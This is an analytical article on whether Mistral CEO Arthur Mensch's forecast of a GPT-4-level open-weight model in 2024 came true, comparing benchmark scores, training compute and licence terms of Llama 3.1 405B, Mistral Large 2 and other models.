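# Arthur Mensch's forecast of a GPT-4-level open-weight model in 2024

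## What Mensch said and what would count as success

Arthur Mensch is a French machine-learning researcher and the chief executive of Mistral AI, a Paris company that builds large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In late 2023 and early 2024, a forecast circulated under his name or his company's that an openly released model would match GPT-4, then the strongest model from the American company OpenAI, by the end of 2024. The forecast is hard to score because Mensch's exact words are hard to establish, and the versions that people repeated do not all make the same claim.

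OpenAI kept GPT-4 proprietary. Users of a proprietary model can only send prompts through an application programming interface (API), a connection to the company's servers, and receive outputs (Fortune, 2025). With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers that training produces, and run the model themselves. A bank can keep such a model on its own machines, a researcher can examine its internals, and the developer cannot take back the copies. "Open source" also requires a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model for any purpose. In 2023 people in the industry often used the two terms interchangeably, which is partly why the forecast is disputed.

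### Mistral at the end of 2023

Mensch founded Mistral in early 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who both came from Meta, the company behind the Llama series of open-weight models. According to École Polytechnique (2023), where he and Lample both studied, Mensch was 31 in December 2023 and had spent nearly three years at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. There he co-wrote the 2022 "Chinchilla" paper, an influential study of how to divide a computing budget between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on.

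The firm was tiny and, for its size, very rich. Mediavilla (2023), in *IA : ces champions européens qui s'imposent dans la course*, an article in Le Figaro, counted 22 employees and a new funding round of €385 million, on top of €105 million raised earlier in the year. (It has grown a good deal since. In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion, according to the CEOInterviews.AI profile *Arthur Mensch*.)

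By then Mistral had released two models that anyone could download. Mistral 7B, a small model, came out in September 2023, and users had downloaded it a million times by December. That month Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B as an 87-gigabyte file on a peer-to-peer network, and published a write-up three days later. Mixtral is a "mixture of experts", in which a routing component sends each piece of text to only a few of the model's sub-networks, so it takes less computation to run than its full size suggests. Both models carried the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, modification and redistribution.

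Mistral reported that Mixtral beat GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT and a generation older than GPT-4, on most benchmarks. *What If Large Language Models Become a Commodity?* recounted the early 2024 rankings on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that rates models by people's blind votes between pairs of answers. The newest version of GPT-4 ranked first, while Mixtral was about level with GPT-3.5-Turbo in eleventh place. Mistral's best open model was therefore still a generation behind the target.

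Mixtral was not Mistral's best model. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out in December that Mistral's new paid API listed Mixtral as "Mistral-small". Above it was a closed model, Mistral-medium, which the company described as competitive with GPT-4. Mistral had a habit of giving models away, but it was charging for this one. Any promise to open a GPT-4-level model therefore depended partly on Mistral's research and partly on its willingness to stop charging for such a model.

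### The statements in order

Mistral set out its earliest targets in a 2023 strategy memo, which The Decoder quoted. The company planned to release a family of text models by the end of 2023, only some of them open source, and expected the family to beat GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard chatbot by a "significant margin". It also aimed to be distributing the best open-source text model by the end of June 2024.

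That is a company plan with a date, and it differs from the GPT-4 forecast because it compares Mistral's model with other open models. Mistral could have met it with a model far below GPT-4, so long as Meta and everyone else did worse. It could also have missed it in a year when open models overtook GPT-4, if another developer made the best one.

When Mistral 7B came out in September 2023, Mensch told Sifted, a news outlet that covers European start-ups, that some of the company's models would be fully open source and licensed for commercial use, like that first release, and that customers would pay for others. One reason he gave for customers to pay was the efficiency of Mistral's best-performing models. Readers of this interview should not have assumed that Mistral's strongest model would be free.

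His podcast appearances that autumn were more general. According to the published summary of No Priors' *Mistral 7B and the Open Source Revolution* (2023), from 9 November, Mensch explained why open source could win "the AI wars". This is a hope about the whole field, and the summary gives no date and makes no comparison with GPT-4. A month later Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had just invested in Mistral, published *Safety in Numbers* (Midha and Mensch, 2023), a conversation billed as comparing the performance of open and closed models at the time. Its published summary gives no forecast about GPT-4 either.

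The forecast most likely originated in a radio interview on 12 December 2023, when Mensch was the guest on *L'invité de 7h50*, the morning interview slot of the French public station France Inter. No transcript or recording has surfaced that confirms what he said there about GPT-4. The remaining evidence is a second-hand report in English. In *10 AI Predictions For 2024*, a Forbes column, Toews (2023) wrote that Mistral had "recently boasted" that it would "open-source a GPT-4-level model sometime in 2024". Toews did not name the speaker or the occasion. Attributing the boast to Mensch is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one, because he was the company's public voice and Toews was writing within days of Mixtral's release, when the interview would still have been recent.

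Mensch's remarks in Le Figaro on the day of the radio interview are on record, but they are vaguer. In a passage on Europe's position, Mediavilla quoted him as saying "on a bien rattrapé le retard", roughly "we have made up the lost ground pretty well". Mensch also called openness "la manière d'avoir les meilleurs modèles", the way to get the best models. The first remark describes progress already made and the second a belief about method, and neither gives a year or mentions GPT-4. They are consistent with his having made the bolder claim on the radio that morning, but they do not show that he did.

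A claim of this kind could easily grow in the retelling, as happened at the end of January 2024. An anonymous user posted the files of a model called miqu-1-70b online, and people who tried it thought it came close to GPT-4. Mensch acknowledged the leak and added, "We've made good progress since -- stay tuned!" The story spread under Slashdot's headline, *Mistral Confirms New Open Source AI Model Nearing GPT-4 Performance* (2024), and the text below it suggested that, on a generous reading of his comments, the coming model might match or exceed GPT-4. The quoted words contain no comparison with GPT-4, no date and no commitment to release anything openly. A loose remark on the radio could have become Toews's "boast" in the same way, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the December wording.

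In January, L'Express (2024) judged that Mistral was moving towards a hybrid of open base models and closed versions that were more powerful or perhaps more customised. In February the company launched Mistral Large as its answer to GPT-4 and kept it closed, according to The Decoder's *Mistral launches new flagship LLM as European GPT-4 competition*. The investor Elad Gil, in *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, called the company's approach "open core", a software term for giving away a base product and selling better versions or extras.

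In March 2024 Mensch spoke at an event held by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. His host credited Mistral with openly releasing models "approaching GPT-4" (Mensch and Miller 2024, *Open sourcing the AI ecosystem*). Mensch was reportedly less enthusiastic, calling even his closed flagship, Mistral Large, good but not good enough. He was assessing an existing model and made no forecast, but his comment bears on how to read the December claim. If he still thought Mistral's best closed model fell short in March, the company did not yet have a finished GPT-4 rival that it could simply release under an open licence, and it still had to deliver whatever he had promised.

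### Any developer, or Mistral

Judging the forecast right or wrong requires settling three things that the surviving words leave open. The most important is whose model would count. On the broad reading, Mensch was saying that some developer would release an open model at GPT-4's level in 2024, while on the narrow reading he meant that Mistral would.

The only reported wording supports the narrow reading. Toews reports that Mensch "boasted" that Mistral "will open-source" the model, and "boasted" would be an odd word for a prediction about what Meta might do. Mensch's company had also just closed a funding round, which gave him good reason to talk about his own plans.

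The broad reading fits Mensch's wider argument that autumn, which was that open development would produce the best models, whoever built them. Predicting that open models would reach GPT-4's level within a year is a natural way to put a date on that belief. The broad reading also fits why people cared about the forecast. For a hospital or laboratory that wants to run a model of this quality on its own machines, it makes little difference whether the model comes from Paris or California. Finally, the forecast survives only in someone else's paraphrase, so it seems harsh to count it as wrong because of the grammatical subject of that sentence.

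The narrow claim implies the broad one, since a release of such a model by Mistral would satisfy both, while a release by another company would satisfy only the broad claim. If Mensch promised a Mistral model, another company's success would not fulfill that promise, but it would still show that he had judged the pace of open models well.

### Which GPT-4

More than one model was already called GPT-4 when Mensch spoke. OpenAI released the original GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo, a revised version, in November 2023, about a month before the France Inter interview. GPT-4o followed in May 2024.

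The difference between the two versions was large enough that a model could match the GPT-4 of March 2023 and still clearly lose to the one customers could buy in December. When the newsletter Interconnects discussed how close open models were to GPT-4, it based its whole analysis on the original version and warned that GPT-4 Turbo was a step ahead on many benchmarks, especially Chatbot Arena.

An unqualified "GPT-4-level" most naturally means the original GPT-4, the model that made the name shorthand for the frontier. Toews read it this way: he dated GPT-4 to early 2023 and estimated that Mistral would match it more than a year later. GPT-4 Turbo is a fair stricter test, because people usually compare themselves with a rival's current product and Turbo was on OpenAI's price list in December 2023, but it is a poor default. GPT-4o fits worse than either, because OpenAI released it five months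 later and Mensch could not have been referring to it. Using GPT-4o as the standard would test a different forecast, that open models would match whatever OpenAI was selling by the end of 2024.

### How open

The last choice is whether success requires only weights that anyone can download or also a licence that allows free commercial use. The reported wording differs here from Mensch's own usage. Toews wrote "open-source", but he used the word loosely. In the same column he grouped Meta with Mistral as companies that made the weights of their best models public, although Meta's own licence for Llama 2 restricted some commercial users, so a public download is enough by his standard.

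In the interview with Sifted, Mensch distinguished models that were "fully open source" and licensed for commercial use from models that customers would have to pay for. Every model that Mistral had released for download by December 2023 was free for commercial use, so a French listener who heard him promise an open model would have expected something like Mixtral, which businesses could build on for free. It would be a mistake to require the training data and code as well, as stricter definitions of open source do, because Mensch used the term for releases like Mistral 7B and Mixtral, whose training data Mistral had not published.

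A research licence falls between the two standards. It lets anyone download a model and use it for non-commercial purposes, but a company needs a separate agreement to use it commercially. A GPT-4-level model released on those terms would count as open by Toews's standard, but by Mensch's it would belong with the models that customers pay for.

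## Whether any open-weight model of 2024 matched GPT-4

By the end of July 2024, anyone with enough hardware could download and run a model about as good as GPT-4. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July, and Mistral released Mistral Large 2 the next day. Llama 3.1 405B matched both the original GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The evidence for Mistral Large 2 is nearly as strong but relies more on Mistral's own figures. People judged such models by their scores on fixed tests, votes on Chatbot Arena and the computation used to train them, and all three measures can be misleading.

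### Fixed tests

In a fixed test, every model answers the same questions and is scored on how many it gets right. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. HumanEval has short Python programming tasks, and a program counts as right if it passes a set of checks. GSM8K has school-level math word problems, and MATH has harder math problems. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists scores for the original GPT-4 of 86.4% on MMLU, 67.0% on HumanEval and 92.0% on GSM8K.

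OpenAI measured those scores on the base model, meaning GPT-4 after it had learned to predict text but before the further training that turns such a model into an assistant. That further training can greatly improve programming scores. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, reports that Llama 3.1 405B scored 61.0% on HumanEval as a base model and 89.0% as an assistant. Comparing a newer assistant with GPT-4's 67.0% therefore strongly favors the newer model. Mixtral 8x22B, a Mistral model from April 2024, scored above GPT-4 as an assistant, with 75.6%, but well below it as a base model, with 45.1%. MMLU scores are safer to compare, because OpenAI found that the further training made no difference on average to GPT-4's results on multiple-choice exam questions.

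The way testers put the questions also changes the scores. Mistral AI's *Cheaper, Better, Faster, Stronger* (2024), which announced Mixtral 8x22B, reports that the assistant version scored 44.6% on MATH when Mistral took the most common of four answers. Meta asked the same model to reason step by step, took a single answer, and got 54.1%. That 9.5-point difference is larger than most of the gaps people cite between rival models.

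Test questions also leak into training data, because developers train on web text and the tests are on the web. Meta's team looked for runs of eight tokens (words or parts of words) that appeared in both a test and Llama 3.1's training data. It counted 41% of GSM8K as contaminated and estimated that this raised Llama 3.1 405B's score by 1.3 points. For MATH, it counted 1% as contaminated and estimated no benefit. On MMLU and HumanEval, the overlap was so widespread that the team could not estimate the effect. GPT-4's scores have a similar problem, because OpenAI deliberately included part of GSM8K's training set in the model's training data.

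Finally, some tests are too small or too easy to separate good models. If a model answers a share S of N questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(S(1 − S)/N). HumanEval has 164 problems, so a score of 89% has a margin of nearly five points either way. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the original GPT-4 scored 96.3%, which left later models almost no room to do better.

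### Votes on Chatbot Arena

LMSYS, the research group behind the leaderboard, announced in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that it would switch from adjusting ratings after each vote, as in chess, to the Bradley-Terry model, which fits one fixed strength per model to all the blind votes together. If one model's rating is d points above another's, its expected win rate is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A 20-point lead therefore gives an expected win rate of about 53%, barely better than even.

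The method assumes that a model does not change, so LMSYS began to rate each version of GPT-4 separately. The March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June 2023 update 1152, which means that voters preferred the older one about 57% of the time. Versions of GPT-4o differed just as much. Klu's *What is the LMSYS Chatbot Arena Leaderboard?* reproduces a September 2024 leaderboard in which the May version scored 1285 and the version then running in ChatGPT scored 1335.

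Voters also respond to things other than correctness. Meta found that tone, structure and length heavily influenced the results of its own blind comparisons. On the same leaderboard, GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's small, cheap model, is only 12 points below the May GPT-4o. So small a gap is hard to believe as a measure of ability, though it may well be an accurate measure of what people enjoy reading.

A developer can exploit this by tuning a model to appeal to voters. Willison, who wrote about criticism of the Arena in spring 2025, also quoted Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that Meta released a version of a Llama model without such tuning, which therefore ranked lower. An Arena rating may therefore belong to a model that the public can't download. Zuckerberg was discussing a later model than the ones at issue here, and his remark is a reason to treat the 2024 ratings with caution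 but isn't evidence against them.

### Training compute

The third yardstick is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a conventional model, this is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training text. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the figure Meta reported.

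OpenAI has disclosed neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the training of large models, estimates that training took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, based on what it knows about the hardware and the length of the run. Epoch's list of models above 10^25 operations has 33 entries in the version that runs to mid-2025. Eight have no numerical estimate. Sixteen, including GPT-4, have estimates at or above GPT-4's, and of these only Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2 were available to download in 2024.

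Developers learn to get better performance from the same amount of compute. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, well under half of GPT-4's estimated total, but Epoch's method of inferring compute from test scores would have estimated nearly twice Qwen's actual figure. That method's estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The problem is worse for Mistral Large 2 because Epoch based its figure of 2.1 × 10^25 partly on the model's test scores, so the model's apparent tie with GPT-4 on compute is not independent of its results on fixed tests.

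### The other releases of 2024

The table below lists five other downloadable models that were plausible candidates. The MMLU scores are for base models and come from Meta's paper, and the compute estimates are Epoch's.

| Model and developer | Release in 2024 | Parameters | Standing against GPT-4 | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B (Mistral) | 17 April | 141 billion, 39 billion active at a time | MMLU 77.8%, well short of 86.4% | Not on Epoch's list |
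| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 18 April | 70 billion | Level with GPT-4 Turbo in English-language Arena votes | 0.6 × 10^25 |
| Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia) | June | 340 billion | MMLU 81.1%, short | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 19 September | 72 billion | Level with GPT-4o on several measures | 0.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December | 671 billion, 37 billion active at a time | Too late to be first on any yardstick | Not on Epoch's list |

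Users liked Llama 3 70B, but it probably fell short of GPT-4 on harder work. It rose to the top of the Arena's English leaderboard within three weeks, on more than 50,000 votes. *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024), by the site's operator LMSYS, examines why users ranked it alongside GPT-4 Turbo, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. It considers whether easy prompts, duplicate prompts or a few very active users might account for the result. There was good reason to check, because even the revised 70B model that Meta released in July scored 79.3% on MMLU as a base model, seven points below GPT-4.

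The evidence is stronger for Qwen2.5-72B, which Alibaba released in September. Epoch AI's *Mistral Large 2 (Nov 2024)* reports that in Epoch's own tests, the model scored 63% on the hardest problems in MATH, while the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 50%. Qwen2.5-72B also matched GPT-4o on Arena-Hard, which approximates the Arena automatically by having a GPT-4 model compare each answer with one from the original GPT-4. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* lists both models at 0.668 on a scale from 0 to 1.

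### Llama 3.1 405B

OpenAI measured the original GPT-4. Meta tested its own model and, where it could, the later OpenAI models, but used a rival's published score if that was higher than Meta's own measurement. Meta's comparison uses the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. Mistral reported its own scores. The last two rows come from Epoch, whose capability index combines results from many tests into one number.

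| | Original GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, base model | 86.4 | – | – | 85.2 | 84.0 |
| MMLU, assistant | – | 85.1 | 89.1 | 87.3 | – |
| HumanEval, base model | 67.0 | – | – | 61.0 | – |
| HumanEval, assistant | – | 86.6 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 92 |
| GSM8K, base model | 92.0 | – | – | 89.0 | – |
| GSM8K, assistant | – | 94.2 | 96.1 | 96.8 | 93 |
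| MATH, assistant | – | 64.5 | 76.6 | 73.8 | 71.5 |
| Epoch's capability index | – | – | 128 | 128 | 126 |
| Training operations (× 10^25) | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.1 |

As a base model, Llama 3.1 405B scored slightly below the original GPT-4. Meta's paper gives scores for both on six tests, and GPT-4 leads on five of them, mostly by small margins. Its only clear lead is on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, where it scored 87.5% and Llama 82.2%. Llama leads only on DROP, a reading test, by about four points. OpenAI never released GPT-4's base model, so Meta could not rerun it and relied on OpenAI's published scores and test conditions.

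Llama 3.1 405B did better as an assistant than GPT-4 Turbo, which was already an improvement on the original GPT-4. This matters more than the narrow miss on base models, because GPT-4 became known as an assistant and people don't generally use base models. Across the 16 test results in Meta's main comparison, Llama leads GPT-4 Turbo on 14, ties on one and trails on one. Its lead is wide on some of the harder tests, including nine points on MATH and ten on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions.

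Human judges saw less of a difference. Meta collected about 7,000 prompts, 60% of them hard, kept them from the teams that built the model, and asked people to choose between pairs of answers. Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4 Turbo were within the margin of error of each other on nearly every kind of task. Llama did better in longer conversations about reasoning and code, and worse in Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese. Meta ran this comparison itself, so the tie is weaker evidence than an outside result would be, but the Arena's voters agreed with it. According to MSPoweruser's *Meta's Llama 3.1 scores impressive head-to-head comparison to GPT-4o*, Llama 3.1 405B shared third place with a version of Gemini in the Arena rankings at the end of July 2024. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked higher, so the original GPT-4 and every version of GPT-4 Turbo ranked below it.

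The same July ranking put Llama 3.1 405B behind GPT-4o. On Meta's tests, Llama beat GPT-4o on nine of the 16 results but lost on MMLU, HumanEval, MATH and GPQA, which people cite most. Epoch AI's independent figures are closer. Both models score 128 on its capability index, and on the hardest MATH problems GPT-4o scores 51% and Llama 50%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (Aug 2024)*. On a separate leaderboard for code completion, LMArena (the Arena's later name) rated the August GPT-4o at 986 and Llama at 984, which implies a win rate of 50.3% for GPT-4o. Llama was thus roughly level with GPT-4o, and perhaps slightly behind.

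### Mistral Large 2

Mistral Large 2 has 123 billion parameters, less than a third as many as Llama 3.1 405B. It still needs more than 300 gigabytes of graphics-card memory, according to Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-Large-Instruct-2407*, so running it takes a server with several cards. Mistral released the weights under a research licence. Willison called it the second GPT-4-class open-weight release in two days.

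Its base model scored 84.0% on MMLU, 2.4 points below the original GPT-4. This shortfall is small but real, and it is the least favorable comparison available. But on Arena-Hard, where 50 would mean parity with the original GPT-4, Mistral reported a score of 73.2, so the AI judge clearly preferred Mistral's answers. AI judges favor certain styles, so the margin probably overstates the difference in ability.

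Mistral Large 2 scored about five points higher than GPT-4 Turbo on HumanEval and about seven points higher on MATH, but about one point lower on GSM8K. These scores support at most a claim of rough parity, because two different companies produced them, and two companies' results can differ widely, as they did for Mixtral 8x22B on MATH.

Mistral's announcement, which Willison quoted, slightly overstated the model's performance by putting it "on par" with GPT-4o. Mistral Large 2 was well behind GPT-4o on MATH, and Epoch AI's *Mistral Large 2 (Jul 2024)* gives it 126 on the capability index, against GPT-4o's 128. The first Mistral Large, the closed model that Mensch had reportedly thought not good enough in March, has 120 on the same index, so the company had closed most of the gap in five months. It closed the rest with a revised Mistral Large 2, released on 18 November, two days before OpenAI's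 own update to GPT-4o. Epoch AI gives both models 129 on a later version of the index, on which July's Mistral Large 2 has 128, and both solved 50% of the hardest MATH problems.

### Which model got there first

Command R+, which Cohere released in early April 2024, was the first open-weight model to match the original GPT-4 in Arena votes. Llama 3 70B, released on 18 April, was the first to match GPT-4 Turbo in those votes, at least among people writing in English. Llama 3.1 405B, released on 23 July, was the first to match GPT-4 on fixed tests. Its assistant version beat GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU and outscored GPT-4 Turbo on nearly all of Meta's tests. Llama 3.1 405B was probably also the first to match GPT-4's training compute. Nemotron-4 340B, released in June, used about 86% of GPT-4's estimated total, but that estimate is uncertain enough that Nemotron may have used more than GPT-4.

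The measures conflict most for the two models with around 70 billion parameters, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Both fall far short of GPT-4 on estimated training compute. Llama 3 70B also falls short on the fixed tests, which suggests that the Arena's voters overrated it. Qwen2.5-72B does better on those tests than its compute would suggest, and the better explanation is that Alibaba had learned to train more efficiently.

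Neither July model's base version reached GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU. Llama 3.1 405B missed by 1.2 points and Mistral Large 2 by 2.4. Rejecting both models for that seems too strict, because Nemotron-4's score on the same test ranges from 78.7% to 82.6% depending on whether the tester shows it five sample questions first.

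## Whether the licences made the models open

Among the open-weight models of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large 2, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 have the best claims to matching GPT-4. DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-V3 beat the May version of GPT-4o on Arena-Hard, 85.5 to 80.4. The four licences differ a great deal. A business may host DeepSeek-V3 and charge for access, but may not even test Mistral Large 2 for a product it hopes to sell.

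### What each licence permits

Mistral Large 2 came with the Mistral Research License, which lets anyone use, copy, modify and share the model free of charge, but only for "Research Purposes". The licence defines these as personal, scientific or academic research with no direct or indirect connection to a business. A company's employees may not use the model in their daily work, or build a proof of concept that the company intends to earn money from. A company also may not distribute copies, even for free. The same limit applies to modified versions, including fine-tuned ones, and to the text the model produces. Anyone who wants to do more must ask Mistral for permission, which it may refuse.

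Meta's terms are much looser. The licence on the download page for *Llama 3.1 8B*, which also covers the 405B model, allows commercial use, modification and redistribution without a fee. A company needs Meta's permission only if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release. A start-up that passes 700 million later doesn't need permission.

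The other conditions affect more people. Anyone who offers a product containing Llama must display the words "Built with Llama". Anyone who uses Llama or its output to improve an AI model, and then releases that model, must start its name with "Llama". This rule is looser than the one it replaced. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024), a marked-up comparison of the two texts, shows that the previous licence banned the use of Llama's output to improve any other language model. Meta's use policy also prohibits many uses, including military work, weapons development and the operation of critical infrastructure.

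Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement 2024* (2024), which covers Qwen2.5-72B, sets a lower threshold of 100 million monthly users for a commercial product. It doesn't set a date for counting users, so a product could become restricted as it grows. But it has no list of forbidden uses and requires users only to obey the law and export controls.

DeepSeek released the code for DeepSeek-V3 under the MIT License, which permits almost any use, and the weights under a licence it had written fourteen months earlier (DeepSeek, 2023). That licence has no user threshold and expressly allows hosting for paying customers. It forbids any military use, as well as fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights, and anyone who passes on the model or offers it as a service must bind their own users to the same restrictions. In March 2025 DeepSeek released an updated V3 under the MIT License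 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). This removed the restrictions but came three months too late to count for 2024.

Mixtral 8x22B differs from the other models in having a true open-source licence, Apache 2.0, and in falling well short of GPT-4. Mistral AI announced it under the heading "Truly open" and promised use "anywhere without restrictions". The promise is slightly exaggerated, because people who redistribute the model must keep its notices and mark the files they change, but Apache 2.0 does not limit who may use the model or for what purpose.

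### A company of 50 people

Suppose a company with 50 employees sells a tool that drafts replies to customers' emails, and wants to run the model behind it on its own servers.

| Model | May it sell the product? | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | No, not without a separate agreement | Mistral sets the price and may refuse; the ban includes a revenue-seeking prototype |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes, free of charge | Display "Built with Llama", supply the licence, follow the use policy |
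| Qwen2.5-72B | Yes, free of charge | Supply the licence and notices; ask Alibaba for a new licence above 100 million monthly users |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes, free of charge | Supply the licence and write DeepSeek's use restrictions into the customer contract |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Yes, free of charge | Keep the notices if it ships copies of the model |

The company could even sell its Llama product to a firm above Meta's threshold, because Meta exempts customers who receive Llama inside a finished product. But if such a firm had already owned the company in July 2024, the company would be over the threshold too, because Meta also counts affiliates' users.

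A business had two legal ways to use Mistral Large 2. It could buy what NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-2-large-instruct* calls a Mistral Commercial License, or it could pay to use the model through Mistral's API. The API route closed when Mistral retired the model, which the company's documentation page *Mistral Large 2.0* dates to 30 March 2025. Researchers who had downloaded the weights could keep using them, but businesses that had relied on the API had to switch models or negotiate a licence, even though the weights were free to download. The research licence therefore denied businesses independence from the developer, which is much of the reason they want open models.

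### The Open Source Initiative's definition

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. The definition keeps the usual freedoms of open source and requires developers to release what people need to exercise them: the weights, the code used to train and run the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system. Developers do not have to publish the data itself if they have good reasons not to.

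All five models fail the Initiative's definition. Four fail on the licence alone. Mistral Large 2's licence excludes business use, Llama's and Qwen's require very large companies to get permission, and DeepSeek-V3's forbids certain uses, as Llama's also does. Mixtral 8x22B has an acceptable licence but fails because Mistral disclosed almost nothing about its data. When the Initiative tried its definition on existing models, it passed OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and failed both Llama 2 and an earlier Mixtral. A contributor to the Initiative's forum pointed out in *DeepSeek-R1*, a discussion of a later DeepSeek model under the MIT License, that a permissive licence isn't enough to make a model open.

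Meta nonetheless called Llama 3.1 open source. In an open letter published with the model, Mark Zuckerberg compared it to Linux, the free operating system that displaced its proprietary rivals. He argued that developers could adapt Llama to their needs, keep their data on their own machines, run the model cheaply and stop worrying that a supplier would change the terms. When the Initiative published its definition, Meta replied that no single definition of open-source AI existed and that older definitions, written for software, did not fit such complex systems.

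The Initiative objects that a licence excluding certain users and uses leaves the developer in charge. In November 2024, for example, Meta announced that American defense agencies and their contractors could use Llama despite the ban on military work. Users of open-source software do not need such permission. The training data is a further problem, because Meta describes it only as a mix of publicly available material. The European Open Source AI Index, an academic project that grades models on openness, found no documentation of what Meta used.

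The Initiative is right about the term "open source", which had a settled meaning long before 2024 that ruled out discrimination between users or fields of work. Meta is also right about the practical benefits, which reach nearly everyone. The email company, for example, gets almost everything from Llama that it would get from Apache 2.0.

The Open Source Initiative adopted its data requirement ten months after Mensch spoke, so a fair strict standard for his forecast would require only free commercial use. Llama 3.1 405B meets that standard except for a handful of very large companies and some sensitive fields, while Mistral Large 2 doesn't meet it for any company.

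### Why a download is not enough

The lenient standard, that anyone can download the weights, also has a flaw, because it would count a leaked model as open. After the Miqu leak of January 2024, Mensch explained that an employee of an early customer had posted a compressed and watermarked copy of an old Mistral model, which Mistral had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2. He responded with good humor, suggesting on the download page that the uploader might consider giving credit.

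Anyone could download Miqu, so it would count as an open release if availability were the only test. By that test, if Miqu had matched GPT-4, an employee's leak could have fulfilled the forecast against Mistral's wishes. The email company could not have used the model safely, because Mistral had granted no licence and Meta's terms also applied to it as a derivative of Llama 2.

For a release to be open, the developer must at least publish the weights deliberately and tell people what they may do with them. Mistral Large 2 meets both conditions, unlike Miqu.

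### Mistral's licences from 2024 to 2026

Mistral AI launched Mistral Large, a closed model, on 26 February 2024 and announced the same day that Microsoft would offer Mistral's models on its Azure cloud service. Microsoft also invested €15 million in the company. Customers with especially sensitive work could arrange to run Mistral's models on their own systems, with access to the weights, so the company withheld Mistral Large from the public more than from its clients.

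Critics accused Mistral of abandoning openness. Some members of the European Parliament were even angrier, because Mistral had lobbied for lighter rules in the EU's AI Act as a European champion of open models and now had a large American company as a partner. Mensch said Mistral remained committed to open-weight models and that sales would pay for the research behind them.

His answer held up for at least a few weeks, as Mistral released Mixtral 8x22B in April under Apache 2.0, which allows free commercial use. But at the end of May it released Codestral, a programming model, under a new non-commercial licence. Mistral explained that other companies were building high-margin products on its models, which did not always contribute to its own success or research. It released Mistral Large 2 under a research licence in July, and the revised version under the same licence in November. It kept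 Apache 2.0 for smaller models such as Pixtral 12B, which can read images. By the end of 2024 Mistral had therefore released GPT-4-level weights, but not under a licence that allowed free commercial use.

Mistral changed its policy again in January 2025, when it released Mistral Small 3, a model of 24 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0 and announced that it would gradually move its general-purpose models away from the research licence. By March Mensch was again stressing open source in public. In May Mistral released Mistral Medium 3, which it claimed was about as good as GPT-4o. Willison noted in *Medium is the new large* that the model was proprietary, although customers could pay to run it on their own machines. Mistral was still charging for its stronger model, despite its renewed emphasis on open source.

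Mistral Small 3 is the earliest Mistral model free for commercial use that might match the original GPT-4, but the case for it is weak. Mistral compared it with GPT-4o mini, and it scored about 81% on MMLU, five points below GPT-4.

The first clear case is Mistral Large 3, which came out in December 2025, eleven months after the forecast's deadline. Mistral AI released both the base model and the assistant under Apache 2.0 and reported that the assistant debuted second on the LMArena leaderboard among open models that do not reason at length before answering. Open models had passed the original GPT-4 well over a year earlier, so that rank puts it comfortably above the target. Even this release fails the Initiative's definition, because Mistral gave no information about the training data, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3*.

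Mistral has since kept Apache 2.0 for its smaller models, including Mistral Small 4 (Mistral AI, *Introducing Mistral Small 4*, 2026), but not for its flagship. It published the weights of Mistral Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, on 29 October 2026, three weeks after a preview available only through the API. The title of Mistral AI's announcement, *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight*, correctly uses "open weight" rather than "open source", because the licence is a modified version of MIT that restricts some commercial use. Cornelißen's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) explains that a business of any size that sells access to hosted models needs Mistral's permission for any commercial use.

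This allows far more than the 2024 research licence did. The email company could build Mistral Large 4 into its product and owe Mistral nothing. If it added a chat window where customers could ask the model anything, it might count as a hosting business. Cornelißen advises companies in that position to ask Mistral first, because the licence doesn't define how much control customers can have over the prompts.

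## How the forecast compares with others made at the time

In March 2024 Willison counted four new models that could contend with GPT-4, and wrote that there had been none a month earlier. Nobody could download any of the four. So when Mensch made his forecast on French radio in December 2023, Google and Anthropic had not yet matched GPT-4 even with closed models, and he was predicting that an open developer would do so within about a year. Several other people made similar predictions that winter.

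### The odds on Metaculus

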